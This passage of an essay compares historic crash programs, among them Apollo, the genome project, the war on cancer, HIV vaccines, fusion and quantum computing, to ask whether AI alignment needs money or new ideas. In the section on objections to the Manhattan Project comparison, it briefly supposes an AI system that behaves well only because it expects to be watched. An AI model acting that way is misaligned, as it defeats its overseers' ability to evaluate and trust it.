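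NASA still had to choose a route to the Moon, and The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* describes three options. In *direct ascent*, a fully fuelled rocket stage would land on the Moon with the crew and bring them home, which required a launcher far larger than any that existed. *Earth orbit rendezvous* would land a similarly large craft, but crews would assemble it in space from parts sent up in several launches. *Lunar orbit rendezvous* would leave the main ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down and came back.

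The rocket equation shows why the last of these was attractive. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total speed change of about 3.8 kilometres per second, and suitable engines have an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second. The ratio m₀/m₁ is then e^(3.8/3), or roughly 3.5, so every tonne that makes the round trip requires about 3.5 tonnes in lunar orbit at the start. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home aren't needed on the surface, and each tonne of them left in orbit adds only one tonne to that starting weight. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, calculated in 1960 that leaving them there would save half or more of the total weight. His colleague John Houbolt estimated that it would cut the weight leaving Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

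But the plan was dangerous, because nobody had ever joined two spacecraft, and a failed meeting near the Moon would leave the crew with no way home. Houbolt spent 1960 and 1961 trying to persuade colleagues who were mostly indifferent and sometimes hostile, and twice bypassed his superiors to write to NASA's associate administrator. Hansen's chapter on *The LOR Decision* attributes a shift in opinion in 1962 to growing disenchantment with the time and money the giant rocket would take, and to doubts about landing the big craft that Earth orbit rendezvous required. After Wernher von Braun, who ran the centre building the rockets, backed the plan that June, formal approval followed "almost as a matter of course", in the words of Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

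Several people came up with lunar orbit rendezvous independently. Yuri Kondratyuk described the basic scheme in Russia in 1916, and H. E. Ross described it in Britain in 1948. Michael worked it out again without knowing of either, and on the morning he presented it, visitors from the Vought company arrived with their own version. The idea wasn't scarce, though people often credit one man's insight with saving the program. The hard part was getting a large organisation to choose it, which took two years and a good deal of stubbornness.

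Apollo's engineers solved some problems before theory could explain them. The F-1 engine, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, sometimes tore itself apart when its combustion became unstable, and nobody could predict which designs would do so. Over about 2,000 full-scale tests, engineers altered the plate that sprayed propellant into the chamber, set off small bombs inside the running engine to disturb the flame, and kept the designs that recovered. An explanation would have been cheaper, but Apollo could manage without one because it could afford the tests and each test gave a clear result.

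Ten years earlier, in 1951, the rocket equation and lunar orbit rendezvous were both in print. There were no intercontinental missiles or satellites, and the integrated circuits later used in Apollo's guidance computer would not be invented for another seven years. A Moon program started then would have had to pay for large rockets itself, though the armed forces paid for them anyway a few years later. It would almost certainly have missed a 1959 deadline. Apollo still passes the test more convincingly than the bomb does, because the earlier program would probably have reached the Moon before 1969. Most of what it lacked was technology that engineers could develop with enough funding.

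### The human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to read, in order, the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. Its planners proposed to finish in 15 years for $3 billion. Frederick Sanger had published a reliable method for reading DNA in 1977, and machines that automated much of it had been on sale since the mid-1980s. Each reading covered only a few hundred bases, but the work was unusually easy to divide because any number of laboratories could take readings at once.

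In 1990, the planners could not afford to sequence the human genome at existing prices. Reading a base to a finished standard cost between $2 and $5, or $6 billion to $15 billion for the genome alone. Their budget required the cost to fall several-fold, and they set a target of 50 cents a base. The project therefore concentrated at first on better machines, maps of the chromosomes and the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast. In 1998, with more than half of the 15 years gone, laboratories had finished only about 6 percent of the human sequence. By late 2002, the price was below nine cents a base and sequencing was nearly finished. An estimate of progress based on the fraction completed would have been badly wrong in 1998, and claims that some percentage of alignment is done could be wrong in the same way.

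The main scientific dispute was over how to put the pieces of the genome together. The public project first cut the DNA into stretches of about 150,000 bases and mapped where each belonged. It then broke each stretch at random into overlapping fragments, read them, and used a computer to match the overlaps. In 1997 James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed skipping the mapping and breaking up the whole genome at once, a method called *whole-genome shotgun*. Phil Green, who wrote much of the software that the public laboratories used, replied that about half of the genome consists of repeated sequences, so a computer would confuse fragments from different copies. He argued that correcting these mistakes could use up whatever the method saved.

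In 1998, Craig Venter's new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome by the shotgun method in three years, for about a tenth of the public project's budget. Britain's Wellcome Trust responded by doubling its contribution, and the public project moved its finish date from 2005 to 2003 and met it. This is rare direct evidence that a problem was limited by resources, since the sponsors added money partway through and the project finished earlier, as they intended. However, cheaper and faster machines arrived at the same time and account for part of the speedup.

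Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Leaders of the public project then argued that Celera had relied on their data to assemble its draft, so its success didn't show that the shotgun method worked on a human genome. Celera's scientists rejected this. Later projects used the method widely for other large genomes, sometimes with a map. Whoever was right, both methods led to a sequence, and the dispute was over cost and quality.

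Green's worry about repeats partly came true. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly highly repetitive stretches that researchers could not place using short readings. More of the same machines would not have helped. A different consortium filled the gaps in 2022, using new machines that read far longer pieces at a time. The project finished early partly because its planners had defined completion to include only the part of the genome that their methods could sequence.

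A genome project started in 1980 would have had Sanger's sequencing method but no automated machines. If a skilled technician could finish 100,000 bases a year, a rough figure from the mid-1980s, sequencing the genome's three billion bases would have taken 30,000 person-years. A government could have paid for that, but it would have been slow and very expensive. It could more sensibly have paid to develop the machines several years sooner.

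### Why the successes are a biased sample

In all three cases, sponsors committed the large sums only after people with technical knowledge had told them the project was feasible. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, received two reviews of uranium research that he found disappointing, since neither offered the prospect of a weapon soon. He asked Roosevelt for a bigger effort after the British committee supplied a specific plan. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his vice president for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Clinton Brown, who led Langley's lunar studies, had already reasoned that the United States would come second again if it built a space station, because the Soviet Union had larger rockets ready. A Moon landing, he thought, would give the United States time to catch up. The genome project went through a National Research Council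 review in 1988.

This selection can greatly distort the record. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals for crash programs, half need only resources and half lack an idea. If reviewers approve 80 percent of the first group and mistakenly approve 10 percent of the second, sponsors fund 45 programs, of which 40 succeed. Someone who saw that 89 percent success rate might conclude that money solves almost anything, although it could have solved only half of the original list. The rate mostly reflects how well the reviewers chose. Public memory distorts the record further, since people who want a crash program cite Apollo and not the programs that petered out.

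Selection doesn't explain everything, because the experts were far from certain. In 1939 Fermi said that an atomic bomb was unlikely. Late in 1942 Groves heard one expert give the leading plan for plutonium a 99 percent chance of working and another give it 1 percent. But most of the disagreement in 1942 was over whether particular parts, which both sides could name, would be ready in time.

Stine's report also covers U.S. energy research, which had money but did less well. The country spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on it between 1974 and 2008, more than on Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average, so the amount of money doesn't explain the difference. Stine points to Apollo's single aim and single buyer, the government. Energy research had to deliver a varied supply, commercial success and a cleaner environment together, and then persuade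 private companies to use the results. A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" listed seven separate targets, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports a similar objection from British and American researchers, that the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded without needing large numbers of people and firms to adopt anything.

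### Objections to the comparison with AI

Joseph Martin and Marta Halina make the fullest case against using the bomb as a model for AI in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that the basic physics was known before the project began, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. The bomb was also a well-defined technical problem, and everyone involved knew after the desert test that they had succeeded. Researchers don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. The other three differences are that war and exile had brought the best physicists to one country, that no peacetime project could get as much money, and that fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work.

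They wrote in about 2019, and several of their points about AI capabilities have since become less convincing. Technology companies now each spend more on data centres in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The resulting systems prove theorems and write large programs, though the principles behind their abilities are still poorly understood. Building capable AI needed less theory than they assumed. Their claim that the physics was finished by 1942 is also too strong. After the project was under way, physicists twice raised their estimate of how much material a bomb would need, and Groves responded to the second increase by doubling the size of the magnet plant.

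The first two objections matter more for alignment. Van Merwijk agrees with the commenter on his post that the theory of the bomb was considerably more advanced in 1942 than the theory of aligned AI was in 2022. Groves could sensibly respond to bad news by doubling a plant because he knew what the plant was for and what quantity he was short of. Alignment researchers have not agreed on such a quantity, and they have no equivalent of the desert test for a system that may behave well because it expects to be watched.

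Secrecy is another difficulty. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists, it affected everything the Manhattan Project touched, and nobody could have called publicly for such a project at the time. It let Groves make decisions without ordinary political scrutiny. This suited a program that could judge its product by whether it exploded. Secrecy would suit alignment less well if outside researchers are needed to find the mistakes. Martin and Halina do accept one parallel, that the people who built the bomb had little say over its use. In 1945, a group of Chicago scientists urged the government not to use it as a weapon of war, but the government did so anyway.

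## Programs that stalled despite funding: cancer, an HIV vaccine, fusion and Fifth Generation computers

Governments funded the war on cancer, the search for an HIV vaccine, fusion power and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, but all four missed the goals their sponsors announced. They stalled for different reasons, and fusion is a doubtful example of stalling despite funding, because it never received the budgets its planners requested.

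### Cancer

President Nixon modelled the war on cancer on earlier programs that had worked. Congress resolved in 1970 that the country should conquer cancer by 1976, its 200th birthday, and in January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure. The government's history page *National Cancer Act of 1971* records his hope that "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and reached the Moon could conquer the disease. When Congress approved the money in May, Nixon (1971) said that "money alone will not be enough". He also wanted better organisation, with a cancer program that had its own budget and a director who answered to the president. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation.

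Nobody in 1971 knew what turns a normal cell into a cancerous one. Doctors had surgery, radiation and drugs that poison dividing cells, and combinations of those drugs had begun to cure some children with leukaemia. Advocates of the Act expected the same approach to work on other cancers. Many biologists suspected viruses, because some viruses cause tumours in animals, and the institute had been looking for viruses that cause cancer in humans since 1964. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out push for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

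Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt found the missing piece of biology in 1976. Rous sarcoma virus causes tumours in chickens through a single gene, *src*. They made a strand of DNA that would stick to that gene, mixed it with DNA from healthy birds, and found a match. The virus had picked up the gene from a bird's cell. Genes that can cause cancer, called cellular oncogenes, are therefore part of every normal cell, where they help to control growth until something damages them. In 1982 several laboratories showed that changing one chemical letter was enough to turn a normal human gene into one that drives bladder cancer.

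This discovery also explained why a single cure for all cancers was unlikely, since different tumours have different damaged genes. Drugs that block the product of one such gene, like trastuzumab for some breast cancers and imatinib for one kind of leukaemia, reached patients around 2000, almost 30 years after the Act. The 1971 program therefore lacked an idea it needed, but money helped to find it. The National Cancer Institute had helped to pay for the 1976 experiment, partly through the program to find human cancer viruses. The idea still came too late for the promised date, and the virus program was based on a theory that was wrong about most human cancers.

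The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising for 20 years after the 1971 Act and peaked in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34 percent from that peak, according to the American Cancer Society's annual report, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026). The report estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths, and attributes it largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Taxes, laws and persuasion reduced smoking, and that part of the decline didn't depend on any discovery made after 1971, because research had tied smoking to lung cancer by 1950. It came late because governments and smokers were slow to act on the evidence.

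The Cancer Letter's *The War on Cancer* suggests that the improved outlook for patients may be Nixon's greatest legacy. That is fair after five decades of research, but it is a poor guide to what the 1971 money could do by 1976. The American Cancer Society still expects about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, and several common cancers, including breast and prostate, are becoming more frequent.

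### A vaccine against HIV

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She said a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. A government paper of the same date, *Background on AIDS Virus*, made the same forecast. Heckler was forecasting a vaccine to test, though people often remember her statement as a promise of a working one. Her forecast was only about a year too early, since the first human trial began in 1987, according to the review *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*.

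The optimism had some basis. Scientists had recently made a successful hepatitis B vaccine from a protein on the virus's surface, and the early HIV vaccines copied this approach with a protein from HIV's outer envelope. Two large trials of these vaccines failed in 2003. Volunteers had made antibodies that bound to the protein, but the antibodies did not protect them.

HIV differs from most viruses that vaccines have beaten because almost nobody clears it naturally. Most people who catch measles recover and are then immune, so a vaccine only has to imitate the infection. HIV vaccine designers have no natural recovery to imitate. *New HIV vaccine shows unprecedented success in preclinical study* (McCurry-Schmidt) describes how the virus escapes the immune system. It is coated in sugar molecules like those on human cells, it mutates very quickly, and its envelope changes shape as it enters a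 cell, so an antibody that fits one moment no longer fits the next.

The review *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development* compares four later trials in which some volunteers received a vaccine and others a placebo.

| Trial | Began | Volunteers | Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV144 | 2003 | 16,402 adults in Thailand | canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, then envelope protein | 31.2% fewer infections |
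| HVTN 702 | 2016 | about 5,400 adults in South Africa | the same design, adapted to the local strain | no effect |
| Imbokodo | 2017 | 2,636 young women in southern Africa | cold virus carrying genes from many HIV strains, then envelope protein | 25.2% fewer infections, not statistically significant |
| Mosaico | 2019 | 3,900 men who have sex with men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas | similar to Imbokodo | no effect |

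RV144 is still the only HIV vaccine trial to have found a statistically significant benefit, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). The evidence was thin, with 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group. A useless vaccine would produce a gap that large about once in 25 trials, and researchers have now run about ten trials of this kind, so one such result could easily be luck.

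HVTN 702 was a South African trial meant to repeat the Thai result. *Vaccine Efficacy of ALVAC-HIV and Bivalent Subtype C gp120–MF59 in Adults* (Gray, Bekker and colleagues, 2021) reports 138 infections with the vaccine and 133 with the placebo. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most 19 percent. Genoveffa Franchini of the National Cancer Institute thinks the problem was the adjuvant, a chemical added to strengthen the immune response. The South African trial used a more powerful one, and volunteers responded more strongly overall but less to the part of the virus's envelope that seemed to matter in Thailand. The vaccine proteins also came from different strains of HIV, although aidsmap calls the adjuvant the only difference between the two vaccines, and infection was much more common in South Africa. The two trials enrolled more than 21,000 volunteers, but it is still uncertain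 whether the vaccine worked in Thailand and why it failed in South Africa.

The Mosaico trial, which a monitoring board stopped in January 2023, had a clearer result. The vaccine was safe but did not protect against HIV, according to NIH's *Experimental HIV vaccine regimen safe but ineffective, study finds*. One US institute alone spent $56 million on Mosaico and Imbokodo, Physician's Weekly reports.

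Money was fairly plentiful throughout. IAVI (2025), a nonprofit that develops vaccines, notes that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent nearly $600 million on HIV vaccine research in 2022, 81 percent of the world total. But the field had no way to make the immune system do something it almost never does by itself.

HIV vaccine researchers may now have a workable approach. A small number of people who have lived with HIV for years make *broadly neutralizing antibodies*, which block many strains because they attach to parts of the virus that cannot change much. The cells that could develop to make these antibodies are extremely rare. A strategy called germline targeting starts with an injection designed to activate those cells, followed by boosters that increasingly resemble the real virus, so that each one selects cells whose antibodies fit a little better. IAVI's *Vaccination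 induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) reports the first success of the full sequence in monkeys. About 44 percent of the animals developed broadly neutralizing antibodies in their blood. The researchers did not test whether these antibodies would prevent infection, and de Miguel, in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*, notes that no HIV vaccine has yet protected people in a large trial.

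The work took 14 years. Shane Crotty, one of its leaders, calls it an "Apollo moon mission-type" project. Nixon made the same comparison about cancer, but Crotty has better grounds for it, because the team knows which antibodies it wants, which nobody knew in 1984, and can take blood after each injection to see how close it has come.

Meanwhile, funding has become less secure. In May 2025 the NIH said it would stop funding the two research consortia at the centre of this work when their grants ended in June 2026. The advocacy group AVAC estimates their funding at about $67 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the world spends on HIV vaccine research. Michigan Public (2025) reported that human trials of one promising approach were due to start in 2026 and would not go ahead without the money. IAVI and its partners are still planning a human trial of the sequence that worked in monkeys.

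### Drugs against the same virus

Drugs against HIV arrived as quickly as people had hoped a vaccine would. The first, AZT, won approval in March 1987, less than three years after Heckler's announcement, but HIV soon became resistant to it. From 1996 doctors prescribed three drugs at once, which the virus could resist only by acquiring several mutations together. US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half within a year. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a preventive drug injected every six months, none of the more than 2,000 women who received it caught HIV.

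Both efforts faced the same fast-mutating virus, so its difficulty alone can't explain the difference. A drug acts directly on the virus, which depends on a few enzymes of its own. Chemists could add thousands of compounds to infected cells in a dish and see within days which ones stopped the virus from multiplying. Later they could measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood within weeks of the first dose. A vaccine has to work through the immune system, and until researchers knew the antibodies, the only real test was to vaccinate thousands of people and wait years to see who became infected. Extra money therefore bought thousands of attempts a year in drug research, but only a few more per decade in vaccine research.

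### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees. No solid container survives contact with gas that hot, so most designs hold it in place with magnets. The leading design, the tokamak, is shaped like a doughnut.

In 1976 the US government's energy research agency, ERDA, tied the date of a working fusion reactor to the budget. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five levels of funding. ERDA warned that a practical system "might never be built" at the lowest level, which supported steady research at an arbitrary level of funding. The other four led to a demonstration power plant. The yearly averages below are each total divided by the number of years.

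| Level of funding | Demonstration plant | Total from 1978 (1978 dollars) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

The planners clearly thought that fusion was limited by resources. They estimated that spending about 60 percent more per year would cut the wait from 28 years to 16 and slightly reduce the total cost, since there would be fewer years of running costs. But they expected further increases to help less. Raising yearly spending by another two-thirds, from the accelerated level to the maximum, would save only three more years. In the growth equation, the first increase implies a λ above 1, which is suspiciously good, and the second implies a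 λ of about 0.4.

The physics was less certain in the plan than its table of dates suggests. At the aggressive level of funding, a tokamak plant could arrive in 1995 if results were good or 2005 if they were bad, and very bad results would require a reassessment. ERDA thus allowed for the date to vary by ten years depending on the results, compared with 15 years depending on the budget.

Congress never provided the budgets that the 1976 estimates called for. A 1980 law called for a demonstration plant around 2000 but did not fund it. The Office of Energy Research's plan (1985) presented fusion as a "future energy option" and stressed its contributions to basic science. In 1986 the Livermore laboratory in California finished a $372 million magnetic fusion machine of a different design, and the government closed it before it had run an experiment. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11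 billion on fusion in 1990 dollars, while the 1976 estimates implied about $36 billion for the whole program. Congress cut the fusion budget by a further third in 1996.

The physics also produced surprises. A reactor has to hold its heat long enough for fusion to release at least as much energy as was used to heat the fuel. When physicists began heating tokamaks strongly, around 1980, they found that the more heat they put in, the faster it leaked out. In 1982 a German team saw the gas suddenly jump into a state in which it held heat about twice as long. No theory had predicted either effect, so designers had to size each new machine by extrapolating from earlier ones, which is risky when the next machine is much larger.

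In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, also at Livermore, got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it had put into the fuel. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15. The facility had originally aimed to do this by 2012, but its computer models overestimated how evenly the pellet would collapse. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was still far from being a power station. It doesn't use magnetic confinement, and its money came from the nuclear weapons budget, so its success is little evidence of whether the 1976 plan would have worked.

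The National Ignition Facility is still the only machine to have produced net energy from fusion, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which hopes to build the second. CFS raised another $1 billion in August 2026, after $863 million the year before and $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its tokamak depends on magnets made from a class of superconductor that physicists discovered in 1986, in work unrelated to fusion. These magnets produce much stronger fields than older ones, so a smaller and cheaper machine can hold the same hot gas.

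That history supports both explanations. No budget in 1976 could have bought those magnets, and the leaking heat would have surprised a well-funded program too. But a well-funded program would have built its machines earlier, met both the bad surprise and the good one sooner, and perhaps reached a power plant with ordinary magnets at a higher price. Nobody funded such a program, so fusion is not a clear example of either kind of problem. Its supporters, who have budgets to defend, tend to blame the lack of money, and they may be right.

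### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for AI. Its planners hoped for machines that could converse, translate and give expert advice. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who reviewed the project at its end, recalls that it was also meant to raise Japan's prestige and answer the charge that the country only exploited other people's research.

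The project rested on one technical bet, which ICOT, the institute running it, stated openly. Its *Aim of the Project* proposes that the core of future computing would be logical inference from stored knowledge. A medical system, for instance, might hold the rule that a certain drug is unsafe in pregnancy and the fact that a patient is pregnant, and conclude that she should not take it. Much of intelligence was expected to follow from enough rules and a fast enough machine. The engineers therefore built computers in which many processors drew such inferences at the same time, and wrote the software in a logic-based language.

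The Fifth Generation project had the money it needed to build its prototype, which it finished in 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, with around 100 young engineers. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the prototype for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software, and for the "enormous gains" from running processors in parallel. The praise came from sympathetic reviewers. Bibel worked on automated reasoning, and Tick, who wrote *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), had spent more than a year inside the project. But they were probably right about the engineering.

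Hardly anyone wanted the result, because ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that companies had little reason to buy special ones. The ministry ended up giving the software away. The machines also failed to converse or translate usefully. Their designers had assumed that people could write down what an intelligent system needs to know, and that slow inference was the main obstacle. But nobody can write down rules that capture what a chair looks like or which of two translations sounds natural, and systems that learn from examples later overtook the logical approach.

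A budget ten times as large would have made inference faster. The engineers' narrow problem was limited by resources, and they solved it more or less on schedule, but the larger goal depended on an approach they weren't pursuing. This kind of failure is hard to notice from inside a program because every milestone shows progress. The atomic bomb's planners guarded against it by backing four methods at once. That would have helped less here, because learning systems needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1992.

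### What the money bought anyway

The search for human cancer viruses failed in its main aim, because most human cancers are not caused by viruses. But it left behind laboratories with experience in handling retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. Robert Gallo's group at the National Cancer Institute found the first human retrovirus in 1980 and was one of the teams that identified HIV a few years later. Spending on cancer also helped to produce AZT, the first treatment for AIDS, a disease that was unknown when Nixon signed the Act. A chemist made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, and it then sat unused for 20 years.

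This is an argument for funding research on a problem even when an idea is missing, but it's easy to exaggerate. People remember the by-products that mattered and forget the rest, and the same money spent on general biology might have done as well or better. The benefits also arrived unpredictably, so a sponsor who needed the answer by a certain date, as someone worried about very capable AI does, could not have relied on them.

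### Too little money can look like a missing idea

From the outside, an underfunded program looks much like a stuck one. Both miss their dates and come to be seen as perpetually 20 or 30 years from success. Fusion has had that reputation for decades, though for most of that time it received only a fraction of the money its planners had said they needed to meet their dates. The Fifth Generation project is easier to judge. Its sponsors paid for it and its engineers built what they had said they would build, so lack of money is a poor explanation for its failure.

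By that standard, alignment's slow progress so far is weak evidence that it needs a new idea. On Dearnaley's estimates, the field has had less than a hundredth of the work that rocketry took to reach the Moon. We would expect a field that small to progress slowly whether it lacked ideas or resources. But poor funding can be blamed for any failure, since every program could have had a larger budget. The 1976 fusion plan is unusual because it named its budgets and dates beforehand, so people can at least check that the money never came.

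HIV vaccine research could soon become as hard to judge as fusion. If there is still no vaccine in 2036, some people will conclude that germline targeting was the wrong idea, and others will blame the consortia's loss of funding in 2026. Unless someone pays for the human trials, there will be no way to tell which explanation is right.

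## Problems that changed kind: flight, quantum computing, deep learning and mathematics

A problem that lacks an idea in one decade may lack only money in the next, as happened with the atomic bomb. Powered flight and quantum computing changed in the same way once somebody found the missing idea. Neural networks had their central idea by 1986 but needed far more computing power than anyone had then. In 2026, AI systems began to supply the ideas in mathematics, sometimes for a few hundred dollars a problem.

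### Flight

In 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model more than half a mile over the Potomac. Two years later the War Department gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, built a 52-horsepower engine that was probably the best for its weight in the world. In October and December 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the aircraft with Manly aboard, and both times it fell into the river.

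Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They had spent about $1,000 of their own money, and their engine produced about 12 horsepower.

Langley wanted an aircraft that would keep itself level, so he gave the pilot no way to level the wings. The Wrights assumed that an aircraft would be unsteady, like a bicycle, and that the pilot would have to keep balancing it. In 1899 they tested this with a kite whose wings they could twist in opposite directions. By the end of 1902, before they had an engine, they had made hundreds of glides and could control roll, pitch and direction.

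They also found out that the published data on wings were unreliable. Engineers calculated lift from the formula

L = k S V² C

L is the lift, S is the area of the wing, V is the airspeed, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. Handbooks gave k as 0.005 in the units of the time. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long and tested up to 200 small wings in it. They settled on a k of about 0.0033, so the handbook value alone overstated lift by half. Langley had already measured a similar k and had 70 times the Wrights' money, but he had not made control the main problem.

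More money would have bought Langley a stronger frame, but his pilot would still never have practised flying. Some of Langley's defenders thought a stronger frame was all he needed. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, got a rebuilt version of Langley's aircraft briefly off the water, and the Smithsonian claimed for years afterwards that the original could have flown. But Curtiss had changed much of it in the rebuild, and the Smithsonian withdrew the claim in 1942.

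Once the Wrights had shown how to control an aircraft, funding was very effective. Britain and France each built more than 50,000 aircraft during the First World War. The government's mistake in 1898 was to pay for one large machine. Ten small teams with gliders would have cost less, and one of them might have noticed what the Wrights did, because people can fail hundreds of times with a glider at little danger or expense.

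### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to factor big numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption people use. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build one. Even the slightest contact with the surroundings disturbs a qubit, so errors would accumulate long before a useful calculation ended. Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping copies of their data, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination it holds.

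A funder could have paid for better qubits, but any given error rate seemed to limit how long a calculation could run. Shor found a way around this in 1995. His method spreads the information in one qubit over nine, then measures only how they compare with each other, which reveals an error without revealing what they hold. In 1996 and 1997 several groups went further and proved the *threshold theorem*. If each operation fails with probability p, and p is below a threshold p*, then k layers of error correction reduce the failure rate to about

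p* (p/p*)^(2^k)

Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and the hardware fails 0.1 percent of the time. One layer of error correction reduces failures to one in 10,000, two layers to one in a million and three to one in 10 billion. If the hardware fails 2 percent of the time, the same formula gives 4 percent after one layer and 16 percent after two, so error correction makes things worse. With a code that uses seven qubits for each one it protects, three layers take 343 qubits, plus extra qubits for the checking. Below the threshold, a builder can make the computer more reliable by adding qubits, which nobody knew how to do before 1995.

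That still left an enormous amount of engineering. The early proofs gave thresholds as low as one failure in a million operations, and raising the figure to around 1 percent took another idea, a layout called the surface code. In December 2024 Google published results from a chip whose error rate roughly halved each time they enlarged the block of qubits protecting one piece of information, from three by three to five by five and then to seven by seven. This came nearly 30 years after the theorem, which shows that a problem limited by resources can still take decades to solve.

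Better ideas also kept reducing the estimated number of qubits needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the common 2048-bit form of RSA encryption would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware, though that was still far more than the roughly 100 qubits on Google's chip.

In 2026 a machine of that size is still a future threat, but governments are planning for it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST published a plan in October to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallow it under its standards after 2035. NIST noted that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, so the dates reflect how slowly organisations replace encryption more than when the machine is expected to arrive.

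The mathematician Gil Kalai, one of the few remaining sceptics, argues that errors in large quantum computers will be correlated in ways that violate the assumptions of the threshold theorem. Google's team did see bursts of errors about once an hour, and engineers will have to suppress these before a machine can run for a week.

### Deep learning

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Backpropagation, the method that trains it, works backwards from a wrong answer to calculate how much each number contributed to the error, so that all of them can change at once. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, and within a few years Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was using it to read handwritten postcodes.

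Most AI researchers then spent two decades on other methods, because networks small enough to train at the time rarely did better. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took less than a week on two video-game graphics cards. The network's five guesses missed the right label 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Its design was based on LeCun's, with some useful new techniques. Eight years later OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 with several hundred thousand times as much computation.

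A sponsor in 1990 probably could not have bought the 2012 result. The computing power would have cost thousands of times as much, and there was no web from which to collect a million photographs. The computing power later came from companies selling games and the photographs from people posting them online, none of whom were trying to advance AI. A problem can therefore be limited by resources that no budget of the time could provide.

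In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton draws a general rule from this history. He argues that methods that use ever more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of the subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is largely right as history, and the Fifth Generation project fits it well. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning vision networks also relied on human knowledge, because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's rule also has the same selection problem as the list of successful crash programs, because many methods that could use more computing power failed and are rarely written about.

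Recent work suggests that the contributions of ideas and computing power are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain a gain of less than ten times. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run.

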